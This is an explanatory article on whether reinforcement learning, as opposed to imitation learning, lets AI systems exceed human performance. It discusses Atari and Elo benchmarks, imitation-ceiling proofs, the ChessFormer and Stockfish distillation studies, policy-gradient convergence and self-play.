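# Reinforcement learning as a route from human-level to superhuman AI performance

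## What do reinforcement learning, human-level and superhuman mean?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by having it act, scoring the result, and changing the system so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The main alternative, imitation learning, trains a system to predict and reproduce what people did in the same situation. Many AI researchers hold that copying people brings a system to about their level, while learning from results can take it past them. Famous cases support this claim, such as AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without any human games. But "human-level" and "superhuman" are imprecise terms. On one old video game, the same agent scores 156% by the usual human benchmark and 4% by another.

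### A chess program as the example

In a program that is learning chess, the policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each move in each position. The reward is a number that scores the outcome, such as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Most moves don't end the game and so earn no reward, so it is useful to estimate a position's value, which is the total reward to expect from there if a given policy plays on. If the policy wins 60 of 100 games from some position, draws 20 and loses 20, the value is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The same position would have a higher value under a stronger policy.

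Suppose the program's makers have a million games by club players. In imitation learning, those players are the demonstrators, and training adjusts the network until it predicts as well as it can which move a club player would choose. The result of each game doesn't affect training. If club players tend to grab a pawn that loses the game ten moves later, training treats that move as correct.

In reinforcement learning, the program plays games itself, and training makes moves that led to wins more likely and moves that led to losses less likely. The program doesn't need to be shown examples of good moves. It does need opponents, and these are often present or past copies of itself. This is called self-play, and it means the opponents get stronger as the program does.

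Search is separate from training. It is computation at decision time, in which the program looks ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. A program can add search to a policy from either kind of training, so a strong result alone is not enough to determine how much of the strength came from training.

Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human text. This is imitation learning on a huge scale, and the resulting model, before any reinforcement learning, is called a base model. Later training often uses a verifiable reward, which comes from a check that needs no human opinion. Examples include checkmate, which the rules of chess define, a proof checker, and a unit test, which runs a piece of code and compares the output with the right answer. A judge's marks for elegant play would not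 qualify, because they depend on the judge's opinion.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a real system with nearly the same parts. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players move armies over a grid, see only the squares near their own territory, and win by capturing the opponent's base. The policy was a fairly small network that started from random settings. The reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the same network played both sides. Random play almost never captures a distant base, so at first there was hardly any reward to learn from. The researchers therefore started the bases two to six squares apart and widened the gap in stages.

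An earlier learned bot for the game first copied expert replays, then trained by self-play, with extra hand-designed rewards. It reached the top 25 of the public ladder. The newer agent used no human games and came first. The two also differ in network design and simulator speed, so the comparison doesn't show that dropping the human data caused the improvement.

### Measuring a system against people

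Here "human-level" means about as good as a stated group of people on a stated task under stated conditions, and "superhuman" means better than the best people on such a task. "Human-like" instead means resembling what people do, including their mistakes, regardless of the score.

The most direct test is a match against top human players. The Generals.io agent beat Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as its best player ever, by 189 games to 67, and another top player, shimatetsu, by 32 to 18. A longer match gives stronger evidence because luck has less effect on the overall score. If the agent were only as good as its opponent, it would still do at least as well as 32–18 about 3% of the time, but luck is not a plausible explanation for 189–67.

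A percentile ranks a system within a population, so a system at the 90th percentile outranks 90% of the players. Percentiles are easy to understand but can hide large differences among the best players. Straka and colleagues counted 14,616 players on the ladder over two months, which puts 25th place above the 99.8th percentile. Yet the earlier bot, which had placed in the top 25, lost to the new agent 22–1, and its one win came from a connection failure. A percentile also depends on the population being ranked, and people who play ranked games are already better than people in general.

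Elo ratings, which began in chess, put everyone on one scale by using the results of all their games. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a 200-point advantage, −D/400 is −0.5, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76. The stronger player should take about 76 points from 100 games. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a 400-point gap gives 0.91.

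After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant K times the difference between the actual and the expected score. With K = 10, a player rated 200 points above the opponent gains 2.4 points for a win and drops 7.6 for a loss. The rating gap can also be estimated from match results. A 189–67 result is a score of 0.74, which corresponds to a gap of about 180 points, and 32–18 corresponds to about 100.

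An Elo rating is meaningful only relative to the pool of players that produced it, and it depends somewhat on K. When Straka and colleagues recomputed Elo for the whole ladder, their agent led the next player by 137 to 156 points, depending on K. They estimated a 0.3% chance that some other player deserved a rating at least as high as the agent's at K = 10, and a 25% chance at K = 40, where a rating reflects roughly the last ten games.

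### The Atari yardstick

Many tasks have no opponent, only a score. The best-known case is the set of games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s and 80s, which researchers have used since 2013 as a test of general learning ability. Raw scores don't compare across games, because a perfect game of *Pong* is 21 points and other games run into the millions. So researchers convert them into a human-normalised score:

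(agent − random) / (human − random)

Suppose that random button-pressing earns 100 points in some game, a human tester earns 1,100 and an agent earns 2,100. The agent's normalised score is 2,000/1,000, or 200%. If a world record of 20,100 replaces the tester's score, the same agent's normalised score is 2,000/20,000, or 10%.

The measure became popular with DQN (deep Q-network), which DeepMind published in 2015 in a paper with "human-level control" in its title. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) explains that DQN received only the screen pixels, the available actions and the score, with the same settings for all 49 games. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, it learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball could clear the bricks from behind. "Human-level" had a modest meaning, though, as DQN reached over 75% of one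 professional games tester's score in more than half of the games.

The tester who set the human benchmark for Atari practised each game for two hours, and the benchmark is that person's average score over 20 games afterwards, according to *Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017). Tsividis and colleagues recruited online workers who had never played the game in question, told them little more than which keys to use, and let them play for at least 15 minutes. In three of the four games tested, novices reached the tester's score within 15 minutes. The comparison favours the novices a little, because it sets each one's best game so far against the tester's average. Even so, a score that beginners can reach in 15 minutes is an odd threshold for superhuman performance.

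Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, compared agents with the human world record instead of the tester, using the 58 games for which they could find a record. On the old scale, the median record was about 4,400%. Rainbow, then a leading agent, had a median of about 200%, above the tester's 100% but far below the records. The researchers' own improved agent, Rainbow-IQN, had a median of 3.1% on the new scale, meaning that in half of the games it covered at most 3.1% of the distance from random play to the record. It beat the record in four games. They concluded that earlier claims of superhuman play were doubtful, and these results support that conclusion.

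Some of the shortfall came from clipping every reward to between −1 and 1 during training. In *Bowling*, this made the large bonus for a perfect run of strikes count for no more than a single pin, so the agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time.

World records are a harsh standard because each is the best single game any specialist has managed, often over several hours of play. Toromanoff and colleagues compared these records with an agent's average over 100 games, but even the record holder's average would be lower than the record.

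### What Atari agents have done since

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reported the first agent to beat the tester in all 57 games of the standard set. The agent passed the tester in 51 games within 5 billion frames of play. The last game, *Skiing*, took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. The tester was also good at *Skiing*, scoring about 92% of the way from random play to the best possible score. In *Breakout*, the tester was only about 3% of the way to the record. A score of 100% therefore reflects quite different levels of skill from game to game.

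The table shows this for one later agent, Dreamer, with raw scores from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023).

| Game | Random | Tester | Record | Dreamer | On tester scale | On record scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 222 | 742 | 8,647 | 26,010 | 4,960% | 306% |
| *Crazy Climber* | 10,780 | 35,829 | 219,900 | 193,204 | 728% | 87% |
| *Breakout* | 1.7 | 30.5 | 864 | 384 | 1,327% | 44% |
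| *Alien* | 228 | 7,128 | 251,916 | 10,977 | 156% | 4% |

All four results are above the tester, and only *Assault* is superhuman in the sense of beating the best person.

Agents have since broken many more records. The agent in *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) broke 24 across the 57 games, within 1 billion frames. Its mean score on the tester scale was about 10,000%. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts its average on the record scale at 77% and found no agent above 80%. The doubts of 2019 therefore still hold for the set as a whole, but no longer for many individual games. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still normalises by the 2015 tester's scores.

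### Which people, which conditions, which games

The choice of people affects a result most, but the test conditions can matter nearly as much. The same Rainbow-IQN agent beat no human records when each game stopped after five minutes, one when the limit was 30 minutes, and four with no limit. Toromanoff and colleagues also re-evaluated Rainbow under stricter rules. The emulator sometimes repeated the previous action, which stops memorised button sequences from working, and the agent got no signal when it lost a life. Rainbow's median on the record scale fell from 4.2% to 2.6%.

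People also play better under easier conditions. In *Atari-HEAD* (2019), a data set of human play, players had enough time to think about each decision, and they matched or beat the world record in eight games. A turn in Generals.io lasts half a second, so the agent has won only at that pace.

Whether a system counts as human-level or superhuman also depends on how much it has practised. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, list Agent57's score on *Alien* at two points in training. After 1 billion frames it averaged about 3,100, less than half the tester's score. After 90 billion it averaged about 252,900, level with the world record. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, argues that an agent should count as superhuman only if it also learns as efficiently as people do. That seems a fair test of learning ability, but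 a less fair test of what the finished system can do, since a program that can beat the world chess champion is just as strong however long it took to train.

Differences in the amount of practice explain some results that look contradictory. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) tested agents on ten especially hard games with 200 million frames each. The paper's own agent, which learns from a single stream of play, had a median of 69% on the tester scale and a mean of 54%, and no agent tested scored above zero in *Pitfall!*. Agent57 had beaten the tester in all ten games six years earlier, with hundreds of times as much play.

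A high average can hide failures in individual games. MuZero, a DeepMind agent that uses search, had a higher mean than Agent57 on the tester scale, 5,662% against 4,766%, partly because of very high scores in games like *Beam Rider* (27,469%). In *Venture*, it did no better than random play. Badia and colleagues therefore also capped every score at 100% before averaging, so that a very high score in one game could not make up for a low score in another. With the cap, Agent57 averaged 100% and MuZero 90%. Which agent is better depends on whether one needs a high average or needs to avoid very low scores in any game. Researchers who test language models face a related choice when they report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, because it credits a model with its best attempt.

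A superhuman agent can still lose some games. Straka and colleagues call the Generals.io agent superhuman although it lost about a quarter of its games against Mithraaaa. They mean that it ranked first in all ten weekly standings and under every rating they recomputed, and that it was ahead over many games against each of the two strongest humans.

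## Why does learning by imitation tend to stop at the teacher's level?

A chess program that has learned to copy club players perfectly makes good moves and blunders as often as they did, so it gets about the same results. Under a few assumptions, this ceiling can be proved. Imitators do sometimes beat all their teachers, when one of those assumptions fails.

### The objective and the proof

The usual training objective is cross-entropy. For a position x, let f̄(y|x) be the share of demonstrators who play move y, and let f(y|x) be the probability that the network gives to y. The cross-entropy in that position is

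H(f̄, f) = −Σ f̄(y|x) log f(y|x)

where the sum runs over all the moves. Training adjusts the network to make the average of H over the recorded positions as small as possible.

Suppose that in some position 60% of club players castle, 30% push a pawn and 10% lose their queen. A network that gives these moves probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% has a cross-entropy of about 1.85, using natural logarithms. A network that gives them 60%, 30% and 10% has about 0.90, the lowest possible, so the best possible imitator loses its queen in this position one time in ten.

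Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a general version. They assume k demonstrators, each equally likely to be the one who chose the move in any given position, so that f̄ is the plain average of their policies f₁, …, f_k. They also assume unlimited data and a network that can represent any policy. The imitator f̂ with the lowest cross-entropy is then exactly f̄. If R(f) is the average reward that a policy f earns over some set of test positions,

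R(f̂) = R(f̄) = [R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)] / k ≤ the largest R(f_i)

The middle step holds because playing from the average policy is the same as picking a demonstrator at random and playing that person's move. The last step holds because an average can't exceed its largest value. If three players find the right move 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, a perfect imitator of all three finds it 60% of the time.

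The proposition covers single decisions, but similar reasoning applies to a whole game. A perfect imitator that sees all the moves so far produces complete games in the same proportions as the demonstrators did. If each demonstrator contributed the same number of games, the imitator's average score against the same opponents equals the demonstrators' average.

### How small errors grow

Real imitators are imperfect, and on a long task their errors can compound. Suppose a network learns to drive in a racing game from recordings of a person who stays near the middle of the track. The recordings contain almost nothing about what to do at the edge. If the network steers slightly wrong and drifts to the edge, it is likely to make more errors and may never get back to the middle.

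Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J is the total cost over T steps, with each step costing between 0 and 1. The demonstrator's policy is π*, the imitator's is π, and ε is the imitator's error rate in the situations the demonstrator met. Roughly, the chance that the first error comes at any given step is at most ε, and that error can add up to 1 to the cost of each remaining step, or at most T in total. Summing over all T steps gives an extra cost of at most T × ε × T.

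With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the bound on the extra loss is 10. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the extra loss would be 0.1. Doubling the length of the task raises the bound to 40. The loss does grow this way on some tasks, so no better bound holds in general.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The imitator acts, the demonstrator states what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the imitator retrains on all the answers so far. The extra cost then grows in proportion to T, if the demonstrator could recover quickly from the imitator's mistakes. DAgger needs a demonstrator available during training, and it still trains the imitator to do what the demonstrator would do. It helps the imitator reach the demonstrator's level but gives no reason to expect it to go further.

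Later theory has made the squared penalty look less inevitable. Older analyses counted how often the imitator disagreed with the demonstrator. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead analysed cross-entropy, which they call the log loss. They assume that a single network is used at every step and can represent the demonstrator's policy. Under these assumptions, if the total reward for the task has a fixed range, the number of complete demonstrations needed doesn't depend on the task's length. If reward builds up at every step, the imitator's shortfall grows only linearly with the task's length when the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, but it can still grow with the square of the length when the demonstrator's actions vary.

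Robots are a harder case, because a steering angle or a motor force can take any value in a range. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die out on their own. The result applies to any method that learns only from demonstrations and produces a simple policy, meaning one that responds smoothly to the current situation and has no randomness beyond a fixed amount of noise. In their simulation of a deliberately difficult system, every learned policy eventually performed worse than taking no action.

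Some popular robotics techniques avoid the problem, at least in the cases that Simchowitz and colleagues constructed. One is action chunking, in which the robot predicts a short sequence of actions and carries it out before looking again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies this technique and more exploratory demonstrations. The exponential result from Simchowitz and colleagues is also a worst case. When Foster and colleagues trained imitators of a simulated walking robot, which has continuous actions, the imitators' shortfall didn't grow with the length of the walk.

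### Taking the likeliest move

The proof assumes that the imitator samples its moves from the probabilities it has learned. It can instead always play the most likely move, which can make a large difference.

Suppose three players each find the good move 60% of the time and otherwise blunder, each in a different way. A model trained to imitate all three learns to assign a probability of 60% to the good move and about 13% to each of the three blunders. If it samples from these probabilities, it plays the good move 60% of the time, as its teachers do, but if it always picks the most likely move, it plays the good move every time.

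This can work even when every teacher is usually wrong. Suppose each of three players finds the good move 40% of the time and otherwise makes the same blunder, but each player's blunder is different. Their average policy gives the good move 40% and each blunder 20%. The good move is still the most likely because the errors are spread across different moves.

When the players share an error, always choosing their most common move makes an imitator worse instead of better. If all three players choose the same wrong move 60% of the time and the good one 40%, an imitator that samples moves in those proportions plays the good move 40% of the time, while one that always chooses the most common move never plays it.

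Programs usually control this with a setting called temperature, written τ. In the common form, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At τ = 1, the probabilities stay the same. In the example with a good move at 60% and three blunders at 13% each, the good move gets about 87% at τ = 0.5 and 99% at τ = 0.25. Zhang and colleagues proved that an imitator can beat its best demonstrator at a low enough temperature if and only if it would do so by always taking the most likely move.

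They tested this by training networks called ChessFormers on games from Lichess, a free chess site with an archive of about a billion games. Each network learned only from games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The researchers gave it each game as a string of characters and trained it to predict the next character, without giving it the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. They then measured its strength by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish.

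At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, while the network capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. The improvement was big for the network capped at 1000. By the Elo formula, which is close to the rating system used here, a 1500 player should take about 95% of the points from a 1000 player. At a temperature of 1, no network beat its cap, as the proposition predicts.

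Most of the gain came from a few positions. The researchers used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning for the network capped at 1000 after each move in its games. Lowering the temperature raised this chance by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different places.

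The network capped at 1500 may not have improved in the same way because stronger players tend to make the same mistakes, which voting can't remove. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is something like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. In positions that occurred often, players' choices did vary less as the cap rose, but this is modest evidence because there were only three caps and most middlegame positions occur too rarely to measure. The researchers also built an artificial task in which they controlled how much the experts' errors differed. There too, the imitator beat the best expert when the errors were diverse and the temperature was low.

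The result does not show a route to superhuman chess. Even the weakest Stockfish level in the test had a rating of about 1550. Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

### Combining what different teachers know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can surpass its teachers. One is voting, which the paper calls skill denoising. Another is skill selection, in which the model follows whichever source knows the subject. The third is skill generalisation, in which the model combines knowledge from several sources to answer a question that none of them could answer.

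People mostly write about what they know, so demonstrators are not equally likely to have supplied the answer to a given question. This selection can let an imitator outperform all of them. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 10% in the other's, so each scores 50% on an even mix. If the lawyer wrote 90% of the text about law and the cryptographer wrote 90% of the text about codes, an imitator that samples from what it has learned will answer 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the same mix correctly, without any change in sampling temperature.

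To test all three, Abreu and colleagues invented a large set of facts about fictional people, places and organisations. They gave simulated experts partial or mistaken knowledge of these facts, had the experts write paragraphs, and trained language models on those paragraphs.

In the denoising test, each expert knew a random share of the facts and made independent errors on the rest. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, a model that always gave its most likely answer got over 80% right. At a temperature of 1, models stayed close to the level of a single expert. In the selection test, the experts had specialities and wrote more about them. A model could get nearly everything right even when each expert knew only a small part of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their subjects.

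Generalisation, which required combining facts from different experts, was harder. For example, one expert might know which company a person works for and another might know which city that company is in, but neither alone could name the city where the person's employer is based. The researchers trained a model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts within one expert's speciality, then asked it for two-step facts that crossed specialities. It got 34% right, against 20% for guessing based on which names and relations tend to occur together. More varied wording of the single facts raised this to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%, since each step then needed only a fact that some expert had already stated.

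These data are artificial, but they help explain why a language model can know more than any one person. The model was trained on text by both lawyers and cryptographers. It is less clear that any of this produces abilities that people as a group lack. Abreu and colleagues mention a fourth possibility, skill discovery, which their framework doesn't cover. A chess strategy that no person had thought of would presumably count as skill discovery.

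### Predicting people can be harder than being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, raises a different objection to the ceiling. He argues that some text is much harder to predict than to write. Anyone can choose two large primes, multiply them, and write down the product followed by the primes. A model that predicts the primes from the product has to factor it, which is far harder. Similarly, a scientist writing a results section only has to report what happened, while a model predicting that section has to work out how the experiment would go. The training objective therefore keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability.

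This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' proof, which concerns how well the model's output scores. A model that could predict exactly when a club player will blunder might need to understand chess better than the player does. When it generates that player's moves, though, it still blunders as often, because ordinary sampling doesn't use its better understanding. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress playing a character who is more error-prone than she is. Experimental results, by contrast, depend on nature, so no person's skill limits how well a model could predict them. A model that predicted them well enough would be both superhuman and directly useful.

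In *Ilya Sutskever*, a 2023 podcast interview, Patel asked Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, whether predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) could at best match human performance. Sutskever suggested drawing out the hidden ability by asking a good enough model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do, even if no such person exists. He argued that to predict ordinary people well, the model must have learned how their thoughts and ideas lead to what they write, and that it could extrapolate from there. He conjectured, without experimental evidence, that this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

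The main reply, made by several commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, is that a network may not learn superhuman prediction even if its training objective rewards it. One doubted that a network of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of data, could come close to the required accuracy. Yudkowsky answered that the essay targeted a narrower claim, that a system trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than the text. The argument works against that claim and so removes one reason to believe in a ceiling, but it doesn't establish how capable prediction will make any actual model.

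Another commenter raised an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that resembles the one about compounding errors. Each token a model generates becomes part of its input. If a model writing chess commentary wrongly states that the queen has been captured, the rest of the commentary builds on that error and gets worse. Other commenters replied that a model can detect and correct a mistake, as people do when they write. The theory gives their reply some support, because errors need not compound badly when the output consists of discrete tokens, as text does. In simplified experiments with text generation, Foster and colleagues found that the imitator's performance depended little on length, although the results were less clear-cut than for their control tasks.

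Sutskever was later more cautious about scale. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he predicted that making AI models another 100 times larger would make a difference but would not transform what they can do. That doesn't withdraw the earlier argument, but it suggests that he no longer expected scale alone to be enough.

### Imitating a superhuman teacher

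If imitation tends to stop at the teacher's level, a better teacher should raise the limit. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), using Stockfish 16, a chess engine much stronger than any person. They took positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. A network with 270 million parameters learned to predict these estimates. To play, it chose the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without looking further ahead.

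This is imitation in a slightly broader sense, since the network copied the teacher's evaluations and not just its moves. The evaluations contain more information because each position has only one best move to copy but around 30 legal moves, each with a value. In a test with smaller networks, one that learned values solved 83% of chess puzzles and one that copied Stockfish's moves solved 66%. A further test with equal amounts of data suggested that most of this difference came from the larger number of examples.

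With a little help from the chess engine Stockfish, the large network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. When the network's top five moves all seemed almost certain to win, the program checked them with Stockfish and, if Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, played Stockfish's choice among them. Without this step, the network sometimes switched between winning plans and failed to finish the game.

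The student did not overtake its teacher, Stockfish. Against bots, Stockfish was rated 2713 with 50 milliseconds to evaluate each legal move, and the student was rated 2299. That 414-point gap means Stockfish should score about 92% in games between them. Stockfish also solved 99.8% of the puzzles, compared with 95.4% for the student. The student's rating was much higher against people, and Ruoss and colleagues are unsure why. Part of the reason may be that people resign lost games that bots play on, or that ratings from the two groups of opponents aren't comparable.

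The ChessFormers also learned from games on Lichess, and the best of them reached a rating of about 1500. The most important difference between the two projects is probably the teacher. Ruoss and colleagues took only positions from the human games, and relied on Stockfish for every judgement about what to play. The projects also differ in network size and in other ways, so the gap between their results isn't a clean measurement of the teacher's effect.

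They also point out that their method needs a strong teacher and is unlikely to do much better than that teacher. Stockfish had no stronger human players to copy. It combines search with a network trained on the evaluations of an earlier Stockfish, which used rules of thumb from human chess.

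## How can reinforcement learning go beyond its teachers?

Reinforcement learning rewards an action for its result, not for matching what demonstrators did. A chess move that no club player favours can therefore become a program's first choice if the program sometimes plays it and wins more often when it does.

### A choice between three actions

The simplest case is a single decision with an immediate reward. The policy stores a number θ for each action, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities:

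p_a = e^(θ_a) / Σ_b e^(θ_b)

The expected reward is J = Σ_b p_b r_b, where r_b is the reward for action b. A policy gradient method works out how much J would change if each logit rose slightly, then moves each logit in proportion. Raising θ_a increases p_a at the rate p_a(1 − p_a) and reduces each other probability p_b at the rate p_a p_b. So

∂J/∂θ_a = p_a(1 − p_a)r_a − Σ_{b≠a} p_a p_b r_b = p_a(r_a − J)

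An action's logit rises if its reward is above the policy's current average and falls if it is below. The formula has no term for demonstrators, though they can affect the starting probabilities.

Suppose that demonstrators choose among three actions as follows, and that training starts from a perfect copy of them.

| Action | Probability | Reward | First change in logit, p(r − J) |
|---|---|---|---|
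| A | 0.70 | 0.5 | −0.0252 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.6 | +0.0179 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.9 | +0.0073 |

The copy averages 0.70 × 0.5 + 0.28 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.536. Always taking the most likely action would be slightly worse, at 0.5, because most demonstrators make the same mistake. The best possible result is 0.9.

The first update lowers A and raises B and C, but it raises B more than twice as much as C. C has a much bigger advantage over the average, but the policy rarely chooses it, so the factor p makes its update smaller. If each logit moves by exactly p(r − J) at every update, B reaches a probability of about 80% after 80 updates, while C reaches about 6%. B's reward is by then slightly below the average, which is about 0.60, so B's logit is falling while C's is still rising. Someone watching only the average reward might conclude at this point that training had finished. C overtakes B after about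 125 updates and continues towards 100%.

The delay can be much longer. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three actions, whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the policy starts with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% for these actions, it gets close to the best policy within 100 updates. When it starts with 1%, 5% and 94%, it first shifts to the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

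They also proved that learning eventually converges to the best reward. After t updates, the reward is within 1/(c²t) of the best, where c is the lowest probability of the best action at any point in training. If c is ten times smaller, the bound is 100 times larger. Learning can take impractically long on tasks with many steps. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs such tasks where the time required grows exponentially.

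### Finding the action in the first place

The calculation above used the rewards of all three actions. Usually only the reward of the action taken is available. In the basic method, after action a receives a reward R, the logit of a rises by (1 − p_a)R and every other logit falls by its own probability times R. Averaged over many draws, the update is still p(r − J), but a single draw can change the policy a lot. If the first draw is C, its logit rises by 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.88, and its probability goes from 2% to nearly 8%.

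The policy may also go a long time without drawing C. The chance of missing C in 100 draws from the starting policy is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If an action has a probability of exactly 0, the policy never draws it, and the factor p would make its update zero anyway. The formula for p never gives exactly 0, but it can come very close. An action with a probability of one in a million needs about 3 million draws for a 95% chance of appearing. Long tasks make this worse, because the reward may depend on a series of unusual actions. A series of ten actions, each with a 2% chance, would come up about once in 10^17 attempts. This is why the Generals.io researchers started the two bases close together.

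Exploration means trying actions whose rewards are uncertain. The basic method explores a little without an added mechanism, because the factor (1 − p_a) slows its updates as an action becomes more probable. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that, for a single decision in which no two actions have the same average reward, the basic method finds the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate (the multiplier on each update). This result holds in the limit of infinitely many updates and doesn't establish how long finding the best action takes. Some faster methods lack this guarantee and can commit to a mediocre action after a few lucky rewards, then never try anything else.

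A common remedy, entropy regularisation, adds a bonus for keeping the policy random. Mei and colleagues showed that when the true gradient is available, this bonus makes the error shrink exponentially instead of in proportion to 1/t. But the policy that training converges to still takes inferior actions some of the time.

### Improving a policy over many steps

Over a whole game, training relies on values instead of immediate rewards. Write v_π(s) for the value of situation s under policy π, and q_π(s, a) for the value of taking action a once and following π from then on. The policy improvement theorem concerns a new policy π′ that picks, in every situation, an action at least as good as what π would do:

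if q_π(s, π′(s)) ≥ v_π(s) for every s, then v_π′(s) ≥ v_π(s) for every s

The proof replaces π with π′ one move at a time. Suppose a player uses π′ for the first move and π for the rest. By assumption, the expected result is at least as good as using π throughout. The same assumption holds in whatever situation the first move leads to, so using π′ for the second move too can't reduce the expected result. Repeating this until the end of the game replaces every move with one from π′ without ever lowering the expected result. If the task never ends, we also assume that later rewards count for less, so the effect of the moves not yet replaced shrinks toward zero.

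Policy iteration applies this repeatedly. It calculates the value of every action under the current policy, switches to the highest-valued action in each situation, and starts again. If a round finds nothing to improve, no action in any situation has a value above v_π, and the same proof with the inequality reversed shows that no other policy is better. The RL Theory lecture notes *Policy Iteration* prove that the method reaches the best policy after a finite number of rounds when there are finitely many situations and actions.

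The starting policy can be arbitrarily weak. A program could start with a perfect copy of a club player and estimate, for each legal move, how often it would win if the club player took over afterwards. In the first round, the program would reject a queen sacrifice that wins only with precise play, because the club player would get the follow-up wrong. Once later rounds have improved the follow-up, the sacrifice's value rises and the program starts to choose it. Looking ahead with search can also find better moves than the policy's own, and it was central to the Go and chess programs.

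The theorem assumes correct values for every action in every situation, and chess has far too many positions to list. A neural network has to estimate the values instead, which researchers call function approximation. If the true values of two moves are 0.50 and 0.52, an error of 0.03 can reverse their order and make the new policy worse than the old one. Adjusting the network for one position also changes its estimates for others. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns that approximate policy iteration may oscillate between policies, with no guarantee that any of them is good.

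Popular algorithms have this weakness too. In *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025) point out that the widely used PPO (proximal policy optimization) derives from a method whose guarantee of steady improvement requires accurate values almost everywhere. They propose requiring each new value estimate to be at least as high as the last one but never above the policy's true value. The policy can still get worse from one round to the next, but its true value can't fall below the estimate, which never goes down. On simulated robots, versions of this method matched or beat standard ones. Most successful systems have worked without such a guarantee, so improvement has to be measured in practice.

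### Opponents of the right strength

The improvement theorem treats the opponent as a fixed part of the environment. A program that trains only against club players can learn to beat them, but then has little left to learn from. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains this with the Elo formula. If P is the program's expected score, a small gain in rating changes P by an amount proportional to P(1 − P). This is 0.25 between equals, where P is 0.5, and about 0.01 with an 800-point advantage, where P is 0.99. The same improvement in play then affects results about 25 times less, so it is hard to detect in training. The formula is symmetrical, so the program learns just as little from an opponent who nearly always wins.

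Self-play avoids both problems because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the result as a natural curriculum that runs from easy examples to hard ones. No one has to find a stronger teacher, which matters most once the program is better than any person.

However, a program that beats its latest copy hasn't always improved. If a program that plays rock-paper-scissors mostly chooses rock, its next version learns to choose paper, the one after that scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but the fourth is no better than the first. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss can be split into a transitive part, in which each player has a fixed strength and the stronger one wins, and a cyclic part, which works like rock-paper-scissors. Self-play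 works well in games where the transitive part dominates.

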